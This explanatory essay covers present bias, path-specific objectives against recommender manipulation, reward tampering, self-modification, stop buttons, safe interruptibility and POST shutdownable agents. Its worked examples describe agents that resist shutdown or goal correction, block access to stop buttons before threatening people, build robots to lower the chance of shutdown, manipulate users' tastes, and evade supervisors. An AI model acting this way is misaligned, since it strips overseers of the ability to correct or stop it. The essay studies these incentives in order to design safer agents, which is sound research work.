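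Suppose a gym visit takes 6 points of effort now and brings 10 points of health later, and that a person gives later payoffs a weight β of 0.5 relative to immediate ones. When the day comes, the benefit feels like 5 and the effort like 6, so she stays at home. When she thinks about next week, both lie in the future, so she gives them the same weight and wants to go. If she believes her weight is β̂, she predicts that she will go when 10β̂ is more than 6, that is, when β̂ is above 0.6. With a β̂ of 0.55, she is wrong about her weight but correctly predicts that she won't go. With a β̂ of 0.65, she wrongly predicts every time that she will go.

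O'Donoghue and Rabin found that having an additional good option can make such a person worse off. For example, a fully naive person with a β of 0.5 can do a small repair that takes 2 points of effort and brings 30 points later, minus 3 for each day she delays. Doing it today feels worth −2 + 0.5 × 30 = 13, and doing it tomorrow feels worth 0.5 × (27 − 2) = 12.5, so she does it today and gains 28.

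Suppose she could instead do a big renovation, which takes 20 points of effort and brings 100 points later, minus 10 for each day's delay. Doing it today feels worth −20 + 0.5 × 100 = 30, and doing it tomorrow feels worth 0.5 × (90 − 20) = 35. She drops the repair and plans to renovate tomorrow, but she makes the same comparison each day and puts it off for seven days. On the eighth, the renovation no longer looks worthwhile, so she does the small repair for a gain of 7. She has lost 21 points because on each of the seven days she wrongly predicted that she would renovate the next day.

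### Gym members and the contracts they choose

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied the contracts and attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 per visit. A ten-visit pass cost $10 per visit and would have saved them about $600 on average over their membership.

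Members may have chosen the contract because they overestimated how often they would go. In a separate, smaller survey, members expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice the actual rate. At 9.5 visits, a $70 monthly fee comes to about $7.40 per visit, so the contract would have been a sensible choice if their forecast had been right.

Sophistication could also explain part of the overpayment. Someone who knows that she tends to stay at home might prefer a flat fee because it makes each extra visit free, which removes one reason not to go. But she would not overestimate her visits by a factor of two, and she would cancel promptly once she stopped going. Members on monthly contracts, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were in fact 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a full year. DellaVigna and Malmendier's leading explanations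 are that people are overconfident about their future self-control, or about how efficiently they will deal with tasks such as cancelling. The data don't clearly separate these two, but both are errors in predicting one's own later choices.

Firms can profit from these errors. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) works out what a firm would charge customers of each type. Suppose that, for the gym visits described above, a gym offers a month of free entry for 30 points, payable next month. A naive customer expects ten visits with a net benefit of 4 each, for an overall gain of 10. She never goes, so she loses 30 and the gym has no visits to provide for. A sophisticated customer refuses this contract, but she would accept one that also paid her 2 points immediately for each visit. The benefit and the payment would then feel like 5 + 2 = 7, more than the effort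 of 6, so she would go ten times and gain 30 after the fee.

Sophisticated and naive customers therefore both like a contract with a high upfront fee and cheap visits. The sophisticated customer wants it because cheap visits will get her to go more often, while the naive one overestimates how often she will go. For goods that bring pleasure first and drawbacks later, firms instead charge little upfront and a lot for use. A credit card with no annual fee and a high interest rate appeals to people who don't expect to borrow. In the model, competition lowers the upfront fee but doesn't correct the distorted price per use.

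Philosophers usually mean something stricter by exploitation. Rabinowicz, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, discusses arguments that someone with inconsistent beliefs or preferences will accept a series of bets from a bookmaker that together guarantee her a loss. The gym's customer has no guaranteed loss, since she would gain from the contract if she went. The gym profits because it predicts her attendance better than she does, and to do that it only needs to know the average attendance of people like her. A naive customer may lower her forecast after a few months of paying for visits she didn't make, but if she planned with a prior of ten visits a month that she never updated, she would renew every time.

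## Path-specific objectives: a default action in place of a prior

An LCDT agent needs a probability for each action it might take now. A designer can avoid these probabilities by naming one action as the default and working out what would have happened after it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) build a training objective on this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer chooses which parts of the world to protect, a default action, and an imputed policy, the rule the agent assumes its later self will follow. The agent then scores every option as if the protected parts would turn out the way they would have after the default action.

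### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a robust part, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part, which it should not use as a means to its goal. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for (subtle) and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm (manipulable). A person's political beliefs are one example.

Subtlety can have several causes. There may be no acceptable way to rank political beliefs from better to worse, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. They may be unable to enforce a reward, because an agent that alters its own reward mechanism can also remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid a trading program from aiming for a particular market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law regardless of the political consequences.

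Removing the agent's reason to influence a delicate state is enough for safety only if the state is stable, meaning actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. One harmful accident is enough to show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

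### When an agent gains by influencing a variable

In an example with invented numbers, a recommender shows a user one article today and one tomorrow, and earns a point for each click. Today it can show a gardening article, which the user clicks with probability 0.6, or a gossip article, which the user clicks with probability 0.5. The user develops a taste for gossip by tomorrow with probability 0.8 if shown gossip today, and 0.2 if shown gardening. Tomorrow the recommender will show whatever the user is most likely to click. The user will click it with probability 0.9 if they have developed the taste, and 0.5 if they haven't.

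- **Gossip today:** 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.32
- **Gardening today:** 0.6 + (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.18

An ordinary planner therefore shows gossip, although the user likes it less today, because the taste for it makes tomorrow's click more likely.

This is an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues define by a thought experiment. The agent takes its best action, but one variable X takes the value it would have had after some other action a. If this changes the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X:

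E[U with X as it would be after a] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations use the information available when the agent decides. If several policies are equally good, the inequality must hold for all of them. In the example, the best action is gossip, worth 1.32 points. If the recommender showed gossip but the user's taste developed as it would have after gardening, the total would be 0.5 + 0.58 = 1.08. The totals differ, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's taste.

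This definition explains why the incentive requires a path of arrows from the action through X to the utility. The two expectations are equal if the action does not affect X, because X then has the same value whichever action the agent takes. They are also equal if X does not affect the utility.

An agent has an incentive to control something only if it can influence it and would benefit from doing so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but has no move that brings it about. Considering only what would be useful to the program would exaggerate its incentives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar result for a formal definition of intention: an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and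 the outcome affects its utility.

### Scoring an action

The path-specific objective removes the path through the delicate state, here called Z. The agent scores a candidate action a in four steps:

1. It fixes the default action ā and the imputed policy π for its later actions.
2. For a given set of chance events, it works out what Z would be at each later time if it took ā now and then followed π.
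3. For the same chance events, it works out the utility of taking a now and then following π, while holding Z at the values from the second step.
4. It averages the result over the possible chance events.

In symbols:

Score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z(ā))]

Z(ā) is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing Z. Farquhar and colleagues define the objective as a candidate action's advantage over the default action. This subtracts the same amount from every candidate's score, so the ranking is unchanged.

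If gardening is the default, the user has a 0.2 chance of acquiring the taste whatever the recommender shows. Gardening still scores 1.18, but gossip now scores 0.5 + 0.58 = 1.08, so the recommender shows gardening.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The designers then treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its current value in the planning world. Pushing the person no longer clears the path there, so the agent goes the long way.

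The agent can still respond to changes it did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, and averaged 1.43 points. If each push lost the agent 11 points, the same behaviour would average 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. Like an LCDT agent that updates its prior between decisions, this agent can benefit from harm it has already done but has no incentive to do more.

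### Choosing the default

The default makes no difference to the choice between gardening and gossip. If gossip were the default, the taste would have a probability of 0.8 for both options, and gardening would still be ahead by 0.1.

The choice of default matters when the value of an action depends on the delicate state, and a good default is close to what the agent will actually do. Suppose the recommender can also license a gossip series for tomorrow. The licence subtracts 0.2 points and brings 0.4 extra clicks on average from a user with the taste. With gardening as the default, the licence is worth 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.12, so the recommender declines it. With gossip as the default, it is worth 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.12, so the recommender accepts it. But the recommender will show gardening today under either default, so the user will probably not acquire the taste and the licence will lose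 0.12 points on average.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate the state under a policy that the designers trust. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how the state usually changes, without modelling the actions behind it.
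- **Fixed state:** hold the state at its present value. This is the simplest choice and suits states that change little.

Like LCDT's prior, the estimate must not depend on anything the present action can affect. It also should not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply.

Several older designs are special cases. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for real clicks. This amounts to using a fixed state if the model predicts what the original user would click. But if the model's training data include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the recommender's influence still affects the reward. Holtman's agent with an input terminal also uses a fixed state, because it calculates all future rewards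 from the terminal's current value.

### Differences from LCDT

| | LCDT | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer protects | Every other decision | Whatever the designer marks as delicate |
| Source of the substituted values | An average over the own-action prior | The default action and the imputed policy |
| Chance events | The decision still depends on its other direct causes | The delicate state depends on the same chance events as everything else |
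| The agent's own later actions | Do not respond to the present action | Follow the imputed policy and may respond to the present action |

An own-action prior that puts all its weight on ā gives the same distribution as making ā the default action if the protected variable is a decision that responds directly to the agent's action.

Path-specific objectives and LCDT usually differ in what they protect. A recommender with a path-specific objective is allowed to earn a user's loyalty with good articles if the designer marks only the user's taste as delicate, while an LCDT recommender would have to ignore its effect on the user's decision to come back. However, path-specific objectives require the designer to judge which influences are acceptable, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. LCDT doesn't require this judgement once someone has identified the decisions.

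How the agent treats chance events affects how well it plans. Suppose half of all weeks contain an election, and under the default action the user is interested in politics in exactly those weeks. The recommender must decide in advance whether to license live election coverage, which subtracts 0.4 points and earns 1 point if there is an election and the user is interested. If the agent uses the same chance events throughout, interest and elections coincide, so it expects the coverage to earn 0.5 points on average and licenses it. If it instead draws the user's interest separately, even with the correct probability of one half, it expects only 0.25 points and declines. A designer who samples a baseline separately from the rest of the simulation makes this mistake. An LCDT agent avoids it if elections affect the user's decision directly, but loses any connection that ran only through an arrow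 it has cut.

The imputed policy is also more flexible than LCDT's fixed distribution over later actions. In the field example, the designer can impute the policy of harvesting whenever there is a crop. The agent then values planting correctly, at 2 points, without first having to believe that it will probably plant. A mistaken policy still leads to mistaken plans. If the designer imputes a policy of never harvesting, planting looks like a loss of 1 point.

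However, this flexibility again gives the agent a reason to influence its later self. Nora, who will want to stay in the pub once she is there, could again gain by paying a friend to change her mind at ten o'clock. To remove that incentive, the designer would have to mark her later wishes as delicate.

### Why experiments are not enough

The score combines two histories that never occur together. The robust part of the world develops as it would after the candidate action, and the delicate part as it would after the default. Over a single step, an experimenter can measure the two effects separately and combine them. Over several steps this generally fails, because the robust state begins to affect the delicate one. Farquhar and colleagues apply a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. Under this theorem, experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if the action changes a variable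 that influences the outcome through both a permitted path and an excluded one.

Whether a user comes back tomorrow is such a variable. It affects the number of clicks directly, which the designer permits, but it also affects how the user's taste develops, which the designer excludes. Suppose half of all users come back after the candidate article and half after the default article. Users who come back acquire a taste for gossip, and on the third day users click only if they have come back and have the taste. The score depends on how many users would come back whichever article they saw, because the candidate determines whether they return and the default determines their taste. If the same users would return after either article, half of all users click, but if the two articles attract opposite halves, none do.

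An experimenter who shows each article to 1,000 randomly chosen users sees about 500 return in each group, whichever of these is true. Testing more users would not help, because nobody can observe how the same person responds to each article on the same first day.

The designer therefore has to assume something about how the two histories are connected. In a simulation, this is easy because the designer can run the same user twice with the same random numbers. For real users, the designer might assume that the two responses are independent, which gives 25% in this example, or say only that the answer is between 0 and 50%. A wrong assumption makes the agent's plans worse but does not restore its incentive, as long as the substituted values do not depend on the present action.

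Designers also need a correct causal graph and a way to observe the delicate state. Both are hard to get when that state is a person's beliefs.

### The recommender simulations

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built to study recommenders that become more accurate by changing their users (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020). The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty, which determines how often those users visit, and a level of interest in each type of article.

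At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The loyalty of that user type then changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales the interests, so interest in the other articles falls. Krueger and colleagues call this model an extremely crude picture of reality.

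Krueger and colleagues' recommenders were small neural networks that learned only to predict the next click. This training doesn't reward a network for changing its users, because it ignores what happens later. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Over 20 trials, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but their users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. Population-based training favours accurate recommenders, including those that are accurate because their users have become predictable.

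The same effect appeared in a simpler test, where an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its next self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. The agent learns only from its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. It almost never did without population-based training, but it often did when that training used large populations. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's reward from experience, also failed in 10 of 30 runs when started under particular conditions. When an agent that seldom changes its behaviour cooperates, it has usually cooperated at the previous step too, so the reward from the earlier cooperation appears to come from the current one.

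Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any changes it made would affect another learner instead. This "context swapping" largely worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the copies diverge over time and each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced.

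In their own experiment, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust. They kept population-based training but changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had developed without its influence. They estimated those interests in three ways:

- **Policy baseline:** the interests that users would have developed with random recommendations.
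- **State baseline:** the interests that users would have if each type's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.
- **Fixed state:** the users' original interests.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the three versions of the path-specific objective with ordinary population-based training, context swapping and a recommender that chose at random, running 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. The researchers plot the size of these effects but don't give numbers.

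But drift continued under every method. Even random recommendations changed users' interests, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it causes more drift whether or not it has an incentive to. Users' interests are not stable, so removing the incentive could not make the recommender safe.

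The experiment is encouraging but limited. It shows that the objective can weaken a selection pressure on simple networks, but it does not test an agent that plans to change its users. The experimenters also knew every user's exact interests and the rule by which those interests changed, which nobody knows about real people.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, later tested the method in two small games. In one, a player who is strong 90% of the time chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent attacks only players who retreat. Always defending averages 2.9 points and honest play averages 2.8, so the ordinary agent bluffs by defending when weak. Removing the path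 through the opponent's decision removes the reason to bluff, so the agent plays honestly.

In the other game, a second player bets on a number that only the agent can see, and the agent can earn points only by influencing that bet. It usually gains when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because every message scored the same. Sahbane and colleagues' agent learned to report honestly with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps the previous safe policy if the check fails. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from and a definition of deception that a program can check. Their check also went through every possible situation, which would be impractical in a larger problem.

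### Harm without an incentive

An agent can change a delicate state without gaining anything from the change. Suppose the user clicks on gossip today with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. With gardening as the default, gossip now scores 0.7 + 0.58 = 1.28 and gardening still scores 1.18, so the path-specific recommender shows gossip. The chance that the user acquires the taste rises from 0.2 to 0.8, as it would under a recommender with an incentive to cause this. Farquhar and colleagues give a more serious example, in which the articles that most interest a user also happen to radicalise them.

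*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, which includes accidental side effects. Under this definition, an objective creates such an incentive if success at it reliably changes what people want, even if the agent does not benefit from the change. Carey and colleagues similarly added "impact incentives" in a 2025 revision of their paper, to cover whatever an agent tends to affect, intentionally or not. Under these broader definitions, the recommender that shows gossip would have an incentive to change the user's taste, which it does not have under the narrower one.

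Krueger and colleagues often prefer the narrower aim of giving an agent no incentive to change people's preferences over giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument. An agent rewarded for preventing change might withhold the argument.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead. It compares how a person's preferences would develop under the system's policy and under a reference policy, and restricts how far and how fast the two may diverge. Suppose the reference policy is to show gardening, and the limit on the difference in probability is 0.3. The recommender may not show gossip, even if the user would prefer it today, because the difference would be 0.6. This covers side effects, but it also restricts changes that the person would welcome, and the designer still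 has to choose the reference policy.

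## Assumptions about future interruption, correction and self-change

People who supervise an agent may want to switch it off, override one of its actions or give it a new goal. Each of these interventions changes what the agent does later, so an agent that plans ahead has to make assumptions about them. Those assumptions largely determine whether it tries to prevent the interventions.

Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10% chance of staying on long enough to make 2 more. If it resists, it has no time to make a paperclip now, but its chance of staying on rises to 90%.

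An agent that predicts all this correctly expects 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it resists, so it resists. Now suppose it plans as if the chance of shutdown were some fixed number s that its action cannot change. Allowing shutdown is then worth 1 + 2(1 − s) and resisting is worth 2(1 − s):

| Assumption about shutdown | Value of allowing | Value of resisting | What the agent does |
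|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting lowers the chance from 90% to 10% | 1.2 | 1.8 | Resists |
| The chance is 90% whatever it does | 1.2 | 0.2 | Allows |
| Shutdown never happens | 3 | 2 | Allows |

With a fixed chance, allowing is better by 1 paperclip for any s, just as the plain message was always better than the flattering one. Researchers have built such assumptions into agents in several ways, which differ in what else they make the agent ignore.

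### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their own programs. In its model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy that will select its next action. The agent may also replace its utility function, which changes its later choices indirectly. The model lets the agent make any of these changes at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a design that is safe under this assumption should also be safe for agents with fewer opportunities to change themselves.

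Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Whether it uses the bug depends on which utility function it applies to the future and which policy it expects its later self to follow:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug, because it will then get the maximum score however badly it plays.
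- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function and assumes that its later self will follow its current policy. It is indifferent between using the bug and leaving it alone, because it expects to play equally well either way.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how its later self will behave. It leaves the bug alone, because a later self with a guaranteed maximum score would have no reason to win.

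Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. The ignorant agent makes the same mistake as a naive planner, and it may ruin its own program by accident because it never expects a change to do harm. The realistic agent plans like a sophisticated planner. Any change it makes to itself leaves its later selves choosing as well as possible by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The 2016 proof does not need this condition, so the realistic agent is safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

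However, "safe" here means that the agent keeps pursuing its original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They also point out that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still plan like the ignorant agent, by calculating values as if its policy would never change. LCDT is similar in that the agent knows it influences later decisions but disregards that influence when it acts.

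### Letting people change the goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when a learning agent has a reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's inputs. A chess program tampers with the function if it rewrites the rule for scoring games, and with the inputs if it alters the displayed board so that a lost game looks like a win. The 2016 theorems cover only changes to the reward function.

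An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function has no reason to replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy. But whether it accepts correction from other people still depends on what it expects its later self to do. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day, and tomorrow its owners will switch it to making staples. It can block the switch today, but that leaves it time to make only 9 paperclips.

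If the agent foresees the switch, blocking it is worth 9 + 10 = 19 paperclips and allowing it is worth 10, so the agent blocks it. If the agent assumes that its later self will still be making paperclips, blocking is worth 19 and allowing is worth 20, so it lets the owners make the switch. But it will also prepare for work it won't do. For example, it may spend time today cutting wire for tomorrow's paperclips, although by then it will want to make staples.

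Holtman builds this assumption into an agent whose reward function people can update through an input terminal. The agent's planning world calculates all future rewards from the terminal's current signal, and it contains no arrows from the terminal's later signals to the agent's later actions. The modelled later self therefore keeps working towards today's goal, as the ignorant agent's modelled later self does. The real agent still adopts each new reward function when it arrives, because it then builds a new planning world.

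An agent that planned with the terminal's future signals would try to take over the terminal. In Holtman's example, the reward for success is so large that even a 1% chance of winning a fight with its owners would make the agent start one.

### What an indifferent agent may still do

Holtman's agent is indifferent to the terminal's future signal, but not to the metal and electronics it is made of. The agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the agent's factory and keeping parts and scrap metal closer to it, so that the agent always has an easier source. These arrangements have to exist in the real world, because the agent learns its planning world from what it observes there.

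Holtman uses the same method for a stop button. Pressing it stops the real agent but has no effect on the agent in the planning world, as in the last row of the stop-button table. The planning world also lacks two automatic stops. One triggers after a set time, and the other triggers if the agent's expected utility rises above a limit, which he treats as a sign that the agent has become too powerful.

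Holtman distinguishes between the agent in the planning world and the real agent. Only the first maximises the reward function, and nothing in the planning world depends on whether the button works. The real agent just carries out the actions chosen in the planning world. Holtman therefore argues that expecting a sufficiently intelligent agent to disable a button that limits its reward confuses the two agents. This argument addresses the direct incentive to disable the button, but the modelled people's reactions can create an indirect one.

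For example, the agent might consider threatening people to make them help it produce paperclips. If the planning world models people accurately, the people in it believe the stop button works, so they are more likely to give in when they cannot reach it. The agent may therefore plan to block access to the button before making its threats. In the real world, that would cut people off from a working button. Holtman advises watching for this move and pressing the button first. If the agent predicts that people will always reach the button in time, it has nothing to gain from trying to block them.

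Designers who can read and edit the planning world can also give the modelled people powerful weapons or allies that real people lack, so the agent expects to lose any fight it starts. Holtman warns that this could backfire with the input terminal agent, whose modelled people sometimes attack it because their terminal doesn't work. Stronger attackers would presumably give it more reason to defend itself. For that agent, he prefers to remove some of people's real weapons from the planning world, so that it does not prepare for them. The stop button is one weapon already removed in this way, since the agent plans as if it had no effect.

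None of this ensures that people can stop helper machines the agent builds. The agent would design a helper to earn as much reward as possible in the planning world, where a working stop button has no value. The limit on expected utility might stop the agent before it finished the helper, but it would not automatically stop a helper already running. Holtman considers this problem unsolved.

### Learners whose actions people override

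An agent's training algorithm can also give it an assumption about its later actions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study learning agents that a human operator sometimes interrupts by taking over their actions. They want the agent to learn the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions, so that it neither avoids nor seeks them.

Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm values the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

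Q-learning: reward + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next situation)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken next)

Here γ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. It equals 1 in the following example, which is invented.

A delivery robot can cross a yard for 8 points or use a corridor. The corridor earns 10 points if the robot goes straight through, but on half of its trips there an operator makes it turn back, which earns nothing. Sarsa learns from what the robot does in the corridor, including the forced turns, so it values that route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore learns to take the yard and avoid the corridor, where the operator can stop it.

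Q-learning values the corridor by the best action available there. Going straight through is worth 10, so the robot keeps using the corridor. This amounts to assuming that the robot will always take the best action later and that nobody will interfere. The robot averages 5 points while the operator keeps turning it back, but gets 10 once the interruptions end. It needs some uninterrupted trips to learn what the corridor is worth.

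Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a simple change. They extend the result to idealised agents that no real computer could run.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises this work by adding a rule to the standard model of reinforcement learning. The rule gives the probability that each action takes place, given the situation and the agent's policy. It can represent an operator who takes control, a ban on certain actions or a faulty motor. It can even represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network and lets it act only if satisfied.

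An agent could avoid such interference by changing its situation, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. It could also change its own policy to avoid triggering the interference, for example by making its network look easier to interpret than it really is. Langlois and Everitt work out which training objectives encourage this:

| Method | Later actions that the method assumes | Effect on the agent |
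|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, which compare policies only by total reward | The actions that actually take place | May change its situation or its policy to avoid interference |
| Q-learning | The best actions, without interference | Ignores interference |
| Sarsa, using the action the agent's policy selects | The agent's own choices, without interference | Ignores interference |
| Sarsa, using the action that takes place | The agent's choices after interference | May change its situation to avoid interference |

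In earlier experiments, Leike and colleagues found that Sarsa takes account of interference and Q-learning does not. They suspected this was because Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the behaviour the agent is currently following, while Q-learning is "off-policy". Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not explain the difference. If Sarsa's target uses the action the robot would have chosen in the corridor instead of the one the operator imposed, Sarsa is still on-policy but learns to ignore the operator. They prove that the algorithms converge to the behaviour their analysis predicts, and they observe the same behaviour in experiments.

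The same assumption makes a robot ignore the risk of damage. If a fall might leave its motors unable to carry out its commands, a Q-learning robot still values its later commands as if they would work, so it has no reason to avoid the fall. Before choosing an algorithm, designers therefore have to decide which kinds of interference they want the agent to ignore.

The result also depends on the operator changing the robot's action and not the action's consequences. Suppose the operator lets the robot choose to go straight through the corridor but carries it back to its charger on half of its trips. Going straight through brings 10 points only half the time, so Q-learning also values the corridor at 5 and sends the robot across the yard. A shutdown that ended the robot's rewards would have the same effect, so Q-learning does not by itself solve the stop-button problem.

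### Ignoring only the time of shutdown

Thornley wants an agent that can plan around the possibility of shutdown without trying to influence it. He proposes Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time before shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer a life with more paperclips to one with fewer if both are equally long. It has no preference between lives of different lengths, even if the longer one has a million more paperclips. Thornley defines having no preference as choosing at random.

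This does not mean that the agent chooses at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice, every option leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown, so the agent chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths. Thornley compares the agent to someone who has no favourite ice cream and gets a flavour by spinning a wheel. That person would not bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely. Similarly, a POST-agent should not give up anything it values to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

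A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length. In the paperclip example, if shutdown comes early, the agent makes 1 paperclip by allowing shutdown and 0 by resisting. If shutdown comes late, it makes 3 by allowing and 2 by resisting. Allowing is better in both cases, so the agent always allows shutdown. It can know that resistance would work, unlike an agent that falsely believes its stop button is broken.

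In many useful decisions, the better option depends on when the agent is shut down. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's bank account now, or make an investment that adds $3 later if the agent is still running. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utility for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length really is. With equal weights on early and late shutdown, the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

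Designers can choose other weights during training. If early shutdown counts nine times as much as late shutdown, the dollar scores 9 + 1 = 10 and the investment still scores 3, so the agent takes the dollar. Thornley considers this an advantage over Holtman's approach, because an agent that plans as if shutdown never happens will invest even when it is almost certain to shut down first. He also objects that such an agent has no reason to preserve its ability to respond to a shutdown command. But the weights in Neutrality+ are like a prior that the designer never updates, so the agent does not give more weight to short lives even if it learns that shutdown is very likely tomorrow.

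POST-agents can still avoid accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a collision with a car does not change the length of the agent's life. In his example, a robot that crosses a busy road immediately has a 50% chance of surviving. It earns 4 points if it survives and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it earns 3 for certain, so it waits.

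The neutral agent will, however, take risks with shutdown. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing raises the probability of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, so honest work earns an average of $100 and theft about $3. But theft brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. An agent that assumes it will never shut down also steals, since it compares $102 with $101. Thornley replies that people can shut the neutral agent down and retrain it to care about the law, because it won't resist them. This helps only if they catch the theft and can repair the damage.

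### When the length of a life carries information

Comparing options for each length differs slightly from treating the chance of shutdown as fixed. Thornley discusses a case, adapted from work by Soares and colleagues, in which a coin toss decides whether an agent's last step will bring $0 or $3. The agent always earns $2 before that step. If the toss gives $0, people let the agent continue. If it gives $3, they shut the agent down before the last step with probability 80%. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will lower this probability to 20%.

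Without the robot, the agent reaches its last step 60% of the time and earns the extra $3 in one-sixth of those cases, so a long life is worth $2.50 on average. With the robot, it reaches the last step 90% of the time and earns the extra $3 in four-ninths of those cases, so a long life is worth about $3.33. A short life is worth $2 either way. The neutral agent therefore builds the robot if building it is free, even though the robot's only purpose is to resist shutdown.

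Thornley calls this "managing the news" and doubts that it would cause serious problems, because building the robot uses up resources and the agent itself will not resist once the coin has landed. Still, his figures give some reason for concern. With equal weights on the two lengths, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would build the robot at any price below about 42 cents. An agent that plans as if shutdown never happens would not build it at any price, because it expects to earn $3.50 with or without the robot.

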